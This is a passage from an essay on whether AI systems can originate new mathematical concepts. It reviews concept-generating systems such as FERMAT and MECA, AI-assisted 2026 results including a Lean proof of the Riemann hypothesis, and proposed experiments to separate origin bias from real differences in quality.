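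Refactorable numbers have some neat properties. For instance, every odd one is a square. A refactorable number is divisible by its number of divisors, so if it is odd, it must have an odd number of them. But divisors come in pairs, such as 3 and 15 for 45, unless the number is a square, in which case its square root pairs with itself. The concept is roughly as good as ChatGPT's n-cohesive ring and has the same weakness, since it doesn't seem to have settled any question that people had asked independently of it.

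HR scored its concepts with measures its designers wrote by hand. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* describes one measure that favoured concepts that took few steps to construct, and another that favoured concepts HR used in many later constructions.

### Recognising an interesting problem

Lenat, Fajtlowicz and Colton had to write their ideas of what is interesting as rules. Language models may have picked up such ideas from text. In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues tested how closely the models' judgements of what is interesting match people's.

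The researchers recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through a crowdsourcing website. Each person thought about a problem for at least a minute, then rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. The problems came from American school competitions or were variants that the researchers had written. The researchers also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who judged past Olympiad problems and rated the importance of various reasons for finding a problem interesting.

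Twelve language models rated the same problems. Mishra and colleagues measured agreement by R², the square of the correlation between two sets of average ratings, which is 1 for a perfect match. R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 between each model and the crowdsourced group. It was 0.72 between two random halves of the group itself, so the best models matched average opinion about as well as the data allowed.

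The models were less good at reproducing differences between people. Turning the ratings from one half of the group into those from the other would require moving each rating by 9.5 points on average. For a single model the figure was between 12 and 22 points, but pooling four models' ratings reduced it to 9.

The models also seemed to use different criteria for what makes a problem interesting. Within one person's ratings, interest and difficulty had an average R² of 0.47. For the models designed to reason at length, it was about 0.9 or higher, meaning that their interest ratings closely followed their difficulty ratings. When Mishra and colleagues asked how important various reasons were, such as the statement being "simple and elegant", the contestants' answers covered the whole scale from unimportant to very important. Most models gave only one or two different answers to each question,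 even when asked 50 times.

Models that were better at solving problems did not match human opinion more closely. Mistral 7B, a small model, best matched the spread of human ratings, while the much stronger GPT-5 and o3 were among the worst. All these models are more than a year old, and competition problems are very different from research mathematics.

There is less evidence that models can recognise a good concept. In Gangloff's study, a language model did about as well as computed features on theorems, but it ranked a main definition above an ordinary one only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model dates from 2024, and a newer one might do better.

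### Posing problems

Mishra and colleagues also had three of the models write competition problems. They removed the invalid ones by hand and showed the rest to 30 new participants, who did not know that a machine had written them. The three models' problems received average ratings of 59, 62 and 63 out of 100. These scores are respectable, and origin bias cannot have affected them. But the participants did not also rate human-written problems, so we can't tell which kind they would have preferred.

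The models were much worse at judging these machine-written problems than human-written ones. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34, which could be due to chance. A model that can write a good problem may therefore be unable to pick it out from its other attempts.

Research problems also have to be precise, unsolved and worth solving. In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a team of language-model agents that develops a conjecture together with a partial argument for or against it. For example, suppose two versions of a method for minimising a function use slightly different measures of distance. If the measures curve in nearly the same way throughout some region, a short calculation shows that the two versions take nearly the same step. But the calculation works only if both steps stay inside the region, and whether they do is the open part of the problem.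 Other agents check the argument and judge whether an answer would have research value. The team keeps a conjecture only if the argument makes real progress and leaves a definite gap.

The agents produced 100 conjectures, 92 from published mathematics and 8 from broad open problems. An automated prover spent up to five hours on each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of the unresolved cases to mathematical difficulty and the other 10 to flaws such as a missing assumption. This is good evidence that agents can pose precise, nontrivial problems. It doesn't show that mathematicians want the answers, because a question about plinth numbers could also be precise and nontrivial.

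Another test by the same team is closer to the human standard. For each of 20 papers from after 2023, the agents read seven earlier papers and tried to state the later paper's main result. Their best conjectures scored 69 out of 100 for how well they matched that result, compared with 48 for a simpler system that drafted and revised. So the agents often came close to questions that researchers had thought worth pursuing. However, people had chosen the seven papers with the later result in mind, which narrowed the search, and some of the results may have been in the language models' training data.

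In *Moonshine*, Chen and Jiang (2026) make the bolder claim that their agent can "distill new concepts" from classical problems. Their example starts from the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which is about functions that turn n numbers into n numbers. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is not zero at a point, the function gives different outputs for different inputs near that point. Inputs that are far apart may still give the same output. For example, the function that turns (x, y) into (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has determinant e²ˣ, which is never zero, yet adding 2π to y leaves the output unchanged. The conjecture says that if the function is made of polynomials and its determinant is a non-zero constant, different inputs always give different outputs.

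Moonshine moved the question to a simple type of neural network, with n inputs, n outputs and N units in between, each of which applies the same S-shaped function. Its Neural Jacobian Conjecture says that if the determinant is positive everywhere, no two inputs give the same output. The difficulty depends on N:

- If N = n, the network applies a reversible linear map, then the S-shaped function to each number, then another reversible linear map. None of these steps can turn two inputs into one.
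- If N = n + 1, two inputs can give the same output only if the graph of a certain function crosses zero more than once. Neighbouring crossings would have to go in opposite directions, one upwards and one downwards. But the positive determinant forces every crossing to go the same way, so there can be only one.
- If N is n + 2 or more, the argument about crossings no longer works in general, and Chen and Jiang leave the question open.

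The conjecture is precise, and its first cases have a pleasing explanation. Chen and Jiang do not report what other mathematicians thought of it. It is a weak example of a new concept, because the determinant, the networks and the question already existed. The only new definition is of the networks that satisfy the conjecture's condition. Moonshine posed a problem by connecting two familiar subjects, which Boden would call combination.

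*PatternMiner* (2026) describes a system that derives conjectures from examples. A language model trains small models to predict a mathematical property, examines which features they rely on, and turns those features into a proposed condition. In one study, which used partitions (ways of writing a whole number as a sum), the important features were the largest numbers in each sum, and these led the system to known inequalities. The system also searches for counterexamples and for cases its current conditions don't explain, and uses them to revise the conjecture. Mathematicians have sometimes had to invent new concepts to deal with such exceptions, which raises the question of whether a machine could do the same.

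### Originating concepts

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, introduces FERMAT, a successor to HR in which a theory grows through a series of actions. The theory is a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems. Each action adds a definition or a conjecture, or runs an automated prover to try to settle a conjecture. FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions. For example, one rule adds "there is a z such that" to the relation x × z = y, which defines "x divides y". Another rule counts the values of x that divide y. Requiring this count to be 2 then defines the primes. Four other rules make conjectures, for instance that one property always implies another.

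The number of possible actions grows so fast that FERMAT needs a score to tell it which concepts to build on. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not write the score themselves but evolved it:

1. The language model GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best scoring programs so far and writes new ones.
2. Each new program guides FERMAT through several runs of a minute each.
3. The program earns one point whenever FERMAT reaches an item on a fixed list. For number theory, the list has 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. For a number system with only 27 elements, it has 67 items.
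4. Programs with high averages become the models for the next round. In one version of the method, GPT-4o-mini also extracts useful pieces of code every eight rounds so that later programs can reuse them.

The table shows the average number of listed items that FERMAT found in a run.

| How FERMAT scored concepts | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | The 27-element system |
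|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's preference for few construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote without evolution | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolved programs | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved programs that reuse code | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

When FERMAT started from zero and "next number", it reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. When it started from basic arithmetic, it reached powers and primes, but it made little use of the primes because it had already accumulated too many other definitions. It also gave equality too much weight and so produced many redundant statements. In the 27-element system, it defined the operation of adding three copies of an element together but never conjectured that the result is always zero.

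The evolved scores clearly beat HR's handwritten ones. However, Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved and tested their scores on the same lists, so the scores may suit those lists better than mathematics in general. Also, a new concept would have earned no points, however good it was, because only listed items counted.

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, chose a more advanced concept, *homology*, and did not reward their system for finding it. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces always has V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0 because it has a hole through it. Mathematicians eventually explained the exceptions with homology, which uses algebra to count holes.

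The system received data on hundreds of surfaces made of triangles. Two tables described each surface, one recording which corners each edge joins and the other which edges surround each triangle. The system was given only each table's size and two standard quantities from linear algebra, its rank and nullity. A conjecturing agent combined these numbers into statements, while a sceptical agent worked against it by changing which surfaces its data came from. The conjecturing agent received a large reward for a statement that a prover could prove and a small one for longer statements.

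The number that detects holes, b₁, is the nullity of the edge table minus the rank of the triangle table. For a tetrahedron this is 3 − 3 = 0, and for any ring-shaped surface it is 2. In an experiment with spheres and rings, the full system related b₁ to V − E + F, and no reduced version did. About 5.7% of the full system's statements contained b₁, compared with 3.2% without the reward for provable statements. A version that only fitted formulas to the data never produced b₁ in 750 statements. A useful concept can therefore emerge from attempts to prove things, even if no part of the system scores interest directly.

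AM's critics could reply that people had already described surfaces by linear algebra, which Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge was a historic breakthrough, and that b₁ is then just one supplied number minus another. The researchers also knew which formulas to look for among hundreds of statements. A system without that knowledge would have had no obvious reason to single out the 5.7%.

Neither experiment could have demonstrated a historically new concept, since both compared the results with known mathematics. Refactorable numbers and n-cohesive rings are better evidence that machines can originate concepts, because nobody supplied those definitions, but they are minor concepts. These systems' failure to go further is also weak evidence of a limit, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and Aggarwal and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop.

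### Who made the choices

| System | Starting concepts | Score | Final selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Lenat's set theory | Lenat's heuristics | Lenat, as reader |
| Graffiti | Quantities graph theorists used | Fajtlowicz's filters | Graph theorists, by working on the conjectures |
| HR | Its designers' basic concepts | Its designers' measures | Colton, after checking an encyclopedia |
| FERMAT | Its designers' arithmetic and rules | Programs evolved by a language model | A list from a textbook |
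| Aggarwal and colleagues | Numbers from linear algebra | Provability and length | Researchers who knew the answer |
| Competition problems in Mishra and colleagues | School mathematics | None beyond the request for interesting problems | Researchers removed invalid problems; participants rated the rest |
| MECA | Published papers and open problems | Critic agents | Agents, with quotas for each field |
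| Moonshine | A classical conjecture and a known type of network | The agent's own judgement | Chen and Jiang, who chose the example |

MECA comes closest to doing without people at the last stage, but nobody has shown that its agents' judgements of research value match those of mathematicians. One way to find out is to ask experts directly. In 2026, Quaresma and Graziani analysed a survey of experts on six dimensions of interest in geometry theorems. Gangloff suggests that direct expert ratings would usefully supplement data on which theorems people list or name.

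One proof also seems to set a limit in principle on automating the selection of interesting theorems. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024) show in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* that no algorithm can decide, for every program that produces theorems, whether it will ever produce an interesting one. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and prints an interesting theorem if P ever stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether the new program prints an interesting theorem could also tell whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every P.

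The result rules out a perfect test for all programs, but a particular program could still produce or recognise interesting theorems. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever print the number 7, but it is easy to write a program that prints it.

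## Whether the AI proofs of 2026 contain new concepts

Most programs built to invent concepts were small, while the strongest AI systems of 2026 worked on famous open problems. Their solutions are still relevant because a proof can introduce a new concept. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1995 by linking certain equations to highly symmetric functions, and by 2001 other mathematicians had extended his method well beyond what was needed to prove Fermat's theorem.

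Four results from 2026 are the most useful to examine:

| Result | Who posed the question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The unit distance conjecture is false (May) | Paul Erdős, 1946 | Arrangements of points |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions (July) | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | A polynomial function |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true (November) | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | About 17 million lines of Lean |
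| Some operators have no invariant subspace (December) | Specialists in operator theory, by the 1950s | An operator, in a five-page paper |

People posed all four questions, so in none of these cases did a machine decide what to ask. But Galois also inherited his question, and the concept of a group came from his answer.

### Three counterexamples

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. A square grid with the right spacing gives many such pairs. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point well inside a grid with spacing 1 has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives about eight unit pairs per point. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that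 for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the question both simple to explain and mathematically deep. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he thought nobody should credit the solution itself to a human. That mathematics was algebraic number theory, which Erdős's grid already uses in its simplest form, since a² + b² is the product of a + bi and a − bi. The model took an existing link between two subjects much further, which Boden would probably call exploration, and no new concept is known to have come from it.

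The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which someone found with Anthropic's model Fable, is even easier to separate from any theory. It is a polynomial function that meets the conjecture's condition on the Jacobian determinant but gives the same output for two different inputs. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and substituting the two inputs. It also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because the function can be extended with variables that it leaves unchanged. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Something must have narrowed the search. If mathematicians can identify what did and use it on other functions, they will have gained a method as well as an example.

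An example can create the need for a new concept, though it isn't one itself. The two factorizations of 6 among the numbers a + b√−5 forced mathematicians to separate two meanings of "prime". They may now similarly want to know which of the functions in Keller's conjecture are reversible, and the answer could require a new definition. Quanta Magazine reports on another AI discovery, an object that an influential 1996 paper had asserted couldn't exist. One expert expects mathematicians to generalize it into a "little bit of a zoo".

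The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming vectors that respect addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space maps its axis into itself, so the axis is an *invariant subspace*. In infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line. For example, the operator that turns (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, …) maps no line into itself, but it does map the set of all sequences that start with 0 into itself. The question was whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, has an invariant subspace of some kind, apart from the zero vector alone and the whole space. (The subspace must also be *closed*, meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences.)

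In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace on infinite-dimensional spaces other than Hilbert spaces, so mathematicians already knew this type of object. On 2 December 2026, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that builds such an operator on a Hilbert space. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer checks. Specialists have had only days to study the paper, but it is only five pages long, so they should soon know whether the construction contains an idea they can use elsewhere.

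A single counterexample was enough to settle each of these three questions, so there was even less need than usual for an AI to build a framework. New concepts are more likely to be found in a long proof of a positive statement.

### Two advances before the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from the estimate given by a standard formula. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error at one million is less than 550, and that for larger values the error never grows much faster than the value's square root.

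Riemann's own version concerns the *zeta function*, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends it to nearly all complex numbers s. Each zero of this function adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave grows roughly like x^β, where β is the real part of the zero. Under the hypothesis, every zero lies on the *critical line*, where the real part is ½, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Hundreds of theorems had come to depend on the hypothesis being true, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

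Two earlier results from 2026 are easier to assess than the final proof because people have read them. In August, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to show that slightly more than 2/3 of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of slightly more than 5/12. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, then gave a new proof based on older papers by Enrico Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu, and asked whether somebody could have combined their methods 26 years before Claude. If so, the advance only required someone to connect the papers, without a new concept. But Ye's proof doesn't mean that the connection was obvious, because it is much easier to see that two papers fit together once you know what they prove.

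The second result was a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, one of 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October. It rules out zeros with real part above 7/8. This allows an error of roughly 10²¹ in the estimated count of primes below 10²⁴, whereas the full hypothesis allows about 10¹². But Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), that the vast majority of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

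Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had pioneered some of the techniques in the proof, and they worked with other number theorists to understand it. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof needed no new concepts, contrary to what mathematicians had long expected, and that it revealed hidden connections between old ones. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This is the best evidence in any of these cases that AI solved a great problem without a new concept, because it comes from experts who had studied the proof and whose own methods it used.

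Other people soon built on the October results. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) reaches a weaker bound, 599/600, by working with numbers of the form a + bi. Its author supplied the idea, an OpenAI model wrote the first proof, and the author improved it. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists many more cases. For example, one person used OpenAI's bound on the zeros to prove facts about other number systems, and two others extended a result on multiplying matrices from the complex numbers to arbitrary fields.

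These examples show different degrees of reuse. Citing a theorem requires only that it is true, and extending a proof requires following or adapting the argument. A new concept would have to be useful even to people who were not interested in the original theorem. Nothing on the list clearly meets that standard, but the results were less than two months old when the list appeared.

### The Riemann proof

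Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November in a four-page note. He released the proof itself only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

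The checks took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran his own checks, described on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

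None of this requires anybody to know how the proof works. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read that proof, but about ninety of them and their coding agents soon found that it relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

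Bartosz Naskręcki has mapped the route of Alpöge's proof in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. It has three stages:

1. *Arithmetic.* Take a weighted count of the powers of primes up to x and subtract its expected value. The proof shows that certain combinations of such counts stay below a ceiling only slightly higher than √x over long stretches, each running from a large number Y to Y^(3/2).
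2. *Analysis.* A zero with real part above ½ would add a wave that outgrows this ceiling. Since a wave goes up as well as down, the ceiling is enough to rule out the zero, and the proof doesn't need a matching floor.
3. *Reflection.* Zeros come in mirror pairs around the critical line, so a zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7. The second stage has ruled out the partner, so neither exists.

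Naskręcki describes the last two stages as well understood. The difficulty is in the first stage, so any new concept is probably there too.

One clue is that Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of an easier version of the hypothesis, about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions by building a polynomial that has each solution as a repeated root. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root ten times over, there are at most ten solutions. Differentiating a polynomial can reveal its repeated roots, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

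Alpöge and Claude replaced this repetition with *theta lifts*, an established way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. They looked at chains of lifts, and Claude proposed that a sum over prime powers up to X should use a chain of about √X lifts, or a thousand in a row for X = 1,000,000. Alpöge expected this one line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

A very long chain of theta lifts is the nearest thing to a new concept that anyone has pointed out in the proof. Stepanov's method and theta lifts both existed already, so it could also be a bold combination of familiar ideas. The answer depends on whether the chains have a clean definition and are useful elsewhere, as groups were in subjects unrelated to solving equations. The company Axiom has already extended the method, but only to close relatives of the same problem, namely the Riemann hypothesis for whole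 families of other number systems. McBurnett notes that Axiom's result still depends on three published theorems that the code does not prove.

It is also hard to say how much of the idea was Claude's. OpenAI's October results mostly came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres summarizes, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. By his own account, he steered the work to the right situation, and "then Claude began to leave me in awe". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI couldn't have done it alone. That seems reasonable, but Claude may still have originated some of the ideas, just as two people who develop a concept together both help to originate it.

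Experts first reacted more to the proof's breadth than to any particular concept. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it used much of the Langlands program, the web of conjectures that Zeilberger had attacked. The number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed what its new ideas might lead to. However, the experts were judging an argument that they could not yet follow. Quanta Magazine found that the outline in Alpöge's note made no sense to experts in the field, one of whom took it seriously only because of the Lean code.

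### Zador's map of the proof

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tries to measure the proof's breadth by comparing it with four other proofs written in Lean. AI helped to find the Riemann proof and one of the others, OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. People found the other three: Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, Lennart Carleson's 1966 proof of his theorem on Fourier series, and a 2023 proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

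With Claude's help, Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. He then had each Lean file sorted into a field by its name and the names of the results in it. This allowed him to calculate two numbers for each proof:

- *Fields covered* is the effective number of fields that the steps are spread over. A proof with its steps spread evenly over three fields scores 3, and one with most of its steps in one of the three scores less.
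- *Dependencies across fields* is the share of links between steps that join two different fields, where a link means that one step uses another.

The Riemann proof ranked first on both measures. It spanned 12 fields, and 29% of its links connected different fields. Zador thinks this supports what he had heard mathematicians say, that AI proofs span more areas than human ones.

The comparison, with only two AI proofs, is too small to establish that in general. Length may also explain part of the result, because a proof with 17 million lines has more places where other fields could come in. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the analysis was automatic, and he sorted two of the five proofs more roughly than the rest. Sorting Lean files by field is also unreliable. Another map, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, predicts each file's field from the terms it uses, and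 its predictions match a language model's classification of the file only about half the time.

Even a perfect version of Zador's map would not show whether the proof contains a new concept. The map puts every file into one of 35 existing fields, so a file that defined something entirely new would look like an ordinary part of number theory or geometry. Anyone sorting Galois's memoir by the subjects of 1831 would have put all of it under algebra. The map is evidence that the proof combines many subjects, but a proof can do that with or without new concepts.

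Zador compares Claude's approach to that of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further through the possible moves than a person could. He thinks an AI that has learned from every field can search across all of them at once. This may explain how it finds connections that people miss, but calling the search "brute force" is misleading. Each step of a proof has far more possible moves than a turn in chess, so even a very fast machine has to ignore nearly all of them. Poincaré thought invention consisted of choosing the few useful combinations.

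### Forecasts that new mathematics would be needed

Zador recounts that in March 2026 Tao said a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, five weeks before Alpöge announced the proof, Tao said on a podcast that the problem was still out of reach for AI and that something beyond current AI was needed. He predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

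Tao was far from alone. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date for a proof was still in the 2040s in July and was 2035 just before the announcement, though Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT number theorist who later became one of the first people to compile the proof, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*.

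Tao's October forecast was wrong, but his March forecast may have been right. The quasi-Riemann proof depended on hidden connections between old concepts, and the full proof seems to connect Stepanov's method with theta lifts. If nobody had made that connection before, it would be the second of the two things Tao thought might be necessary. The further assumption that AI could not make such a connection was wrong.

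According to Zador, many people had thought that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take some deep new insight. If they were right, the proof contains that insight, and an AI at least helped to produce it. If they were wrong, existing concepts were enough all along. Either way, their belief that the problem needed new theory was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. It currently looks more likely that they were wrong, because experts who studied the quasi-Riemann proof found no new concepts in it and the known ingredients of the full proof are familiar. But the quasi-Riemann proof was a different argument, so the experts' finding is only indirect evidence.

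Someone who believes that AI cannot originate concepts could reply that the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be highly "algebraic" in Benson-Tilsen's sense, but that reply is harder to defend here than for most of the year's results. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people could once suspect that the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance as the hard case. Benson-Tilsen did not predict that AI would fail on it. But anyone who did so because they thought it needed new concepts now has to accept either that AI can help to produce such concepts or that people are bad at telling which problems need them.

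We can generalize only so far from the problems that AI has solved. An AI that was good at combining existing concepts but unable to form new ones would solve the problems that existing concepts can solve when combined and leave the others open, so its list of successes would look much as it does now. Some problems that resist all current systems might need a new concept, but nobody can yet say which ones.

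### Looking for concepts in the code

The Riemann code almost certainly contains definitions that nobody had written down before. The main theorems depend on 1,484,729 *declarations*, Lean's term for definitions, theorems and various small items it generates automatically, and many of these come from Mathlib. A new definition is not an achievement in itself, as plinth numbers illustrate. The question is whether any of the new definitions would help mathematicians in other work. Gangloff's results suggest that a definition's form reveals little about this, so somebody has to work out what each one does in the argument.

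People began trying almost immediately, usually with the help of AI:

- *Shortening the code.* On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable version of about 300,000.
- *Explaining it in prose.* Rubinstein had Claude, Codex and Gemini write a 265-page guide, followed by a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that states which steps it takes on trust.
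- *Restating the argument.* On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation of the hypothesis from an estimate about primes.
- *Lecturing.* On 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians at Cambridge, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

The shorter version has less than half a percent of the original's lines and 794 files instead of 175,187. Most of the original was therefore padding or repetition, so its line count didn't measure how many ideas it contained. People looking for new concepts also have much less to search in the shorter version. A definition that survived the shortening is more likely to matter to the argument than one that was removed, although it could still be useless for any other argument. Sernau's team may also have added definitions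 that made the code shorter. Those would be worth examining too, because saving work is one thing a good concept does.

The written accounts do not fully explain the part of the proof most likely to contain a new concept. Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. The guide reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Holtz likewise does not derive the arithmetic bound on which the short derivation depends. Both accounts make the later stages of the proof easier to follow, but the hard estimate in the first stage still rests on the Lean code. Until someone explains that estimate, the failure to find a new concept mainly shows that nobody has understood this part of the proof.

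Written accounts can also misrepresent the code. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof. An AI that writes both versions may use one idea in the prose and another in the code. Someone who read only the prose could then miss a useful definition in the code, or credit the formal proof with a concept it doesn't use.

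The Riemann proof is not yet good evidence on whether AI can originate a framework. Nobody has shown a framework that came out of it, but people understand too little of the proof to report that one is missing. Torres notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. The pace of the first two weeks suggests that it could go faster, particularly if AI systems do much of the work, but writing shorter code is easier than recognizing which part of it is a concept worth naming.

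Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts for this subject. In a remark quoted by McBurnett, he treats any real difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, the most valuable concepts may not be in the code, and the people who explain the proof will have to invent them, as Jordan did with Galois's work. They are using AI to draft, search and check, so a good definition could come from them or from the AI. Much of their work is in public repositories, which record when each definition first appeared but not who thought of it.

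## Tests that could separate a missing ability from a biased judge

Everyone who searches the code of the Riemann proof for concepts knows that an AI wrote it. If they find its definitions dull, the definitions may be poor, the readers may be rating them lower because a machine wrote them, or the readers' standard may fail to recognize good definitions. These explanations predict different results if we change what the readers believe, who the readers are or what we measure.

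### Crossing true origin with stated origin

Suppose researchers collect 20 new definitions by mathematicians and 20 by AI systems, each with a page on what it can be used to prove. For every definition, they tell half the judges that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did, regardless of who actually wrote it. The judges rate how interesting each definition is from 0 to 100, and find out who wrote it only afterwards. The average ratings in this table are invented.

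| Invented scenario | Human-made, labelled human | Human-made, labelled AI | AI-made, labelled human | AI-made, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin bias only | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Difference in quality only | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Both | 60 | 50 | 45 | 35 |

If judges have an origin bias, they score the same definitions lower when they are labeled as AI-made, by 10 points in the first and third rows. If the definitions differ in quality, human-made and AI-made ones get different scores under the same label, with a gap of 15 points in the second and third rows. With honest labels, we would see only the first and last columns, with gaps of 10, 15 and 25 points, and couldn't tell how much of each gap came from the label. Many experiments can measure the effect of a label but not of the true source because, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*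 (2026) points out, they usually label only human-made work.

Neither effect shows whether the standard itself is a human bias. If mathematicians undervalue some type of definition whoever writes it, and AI systems write more of that type, the ratings will match the second row. Readers in 1831 might have rated the definition of a group poorly under either label. Equal ratings for human and AI definitions might only mean that AI had learned to please the same judges.

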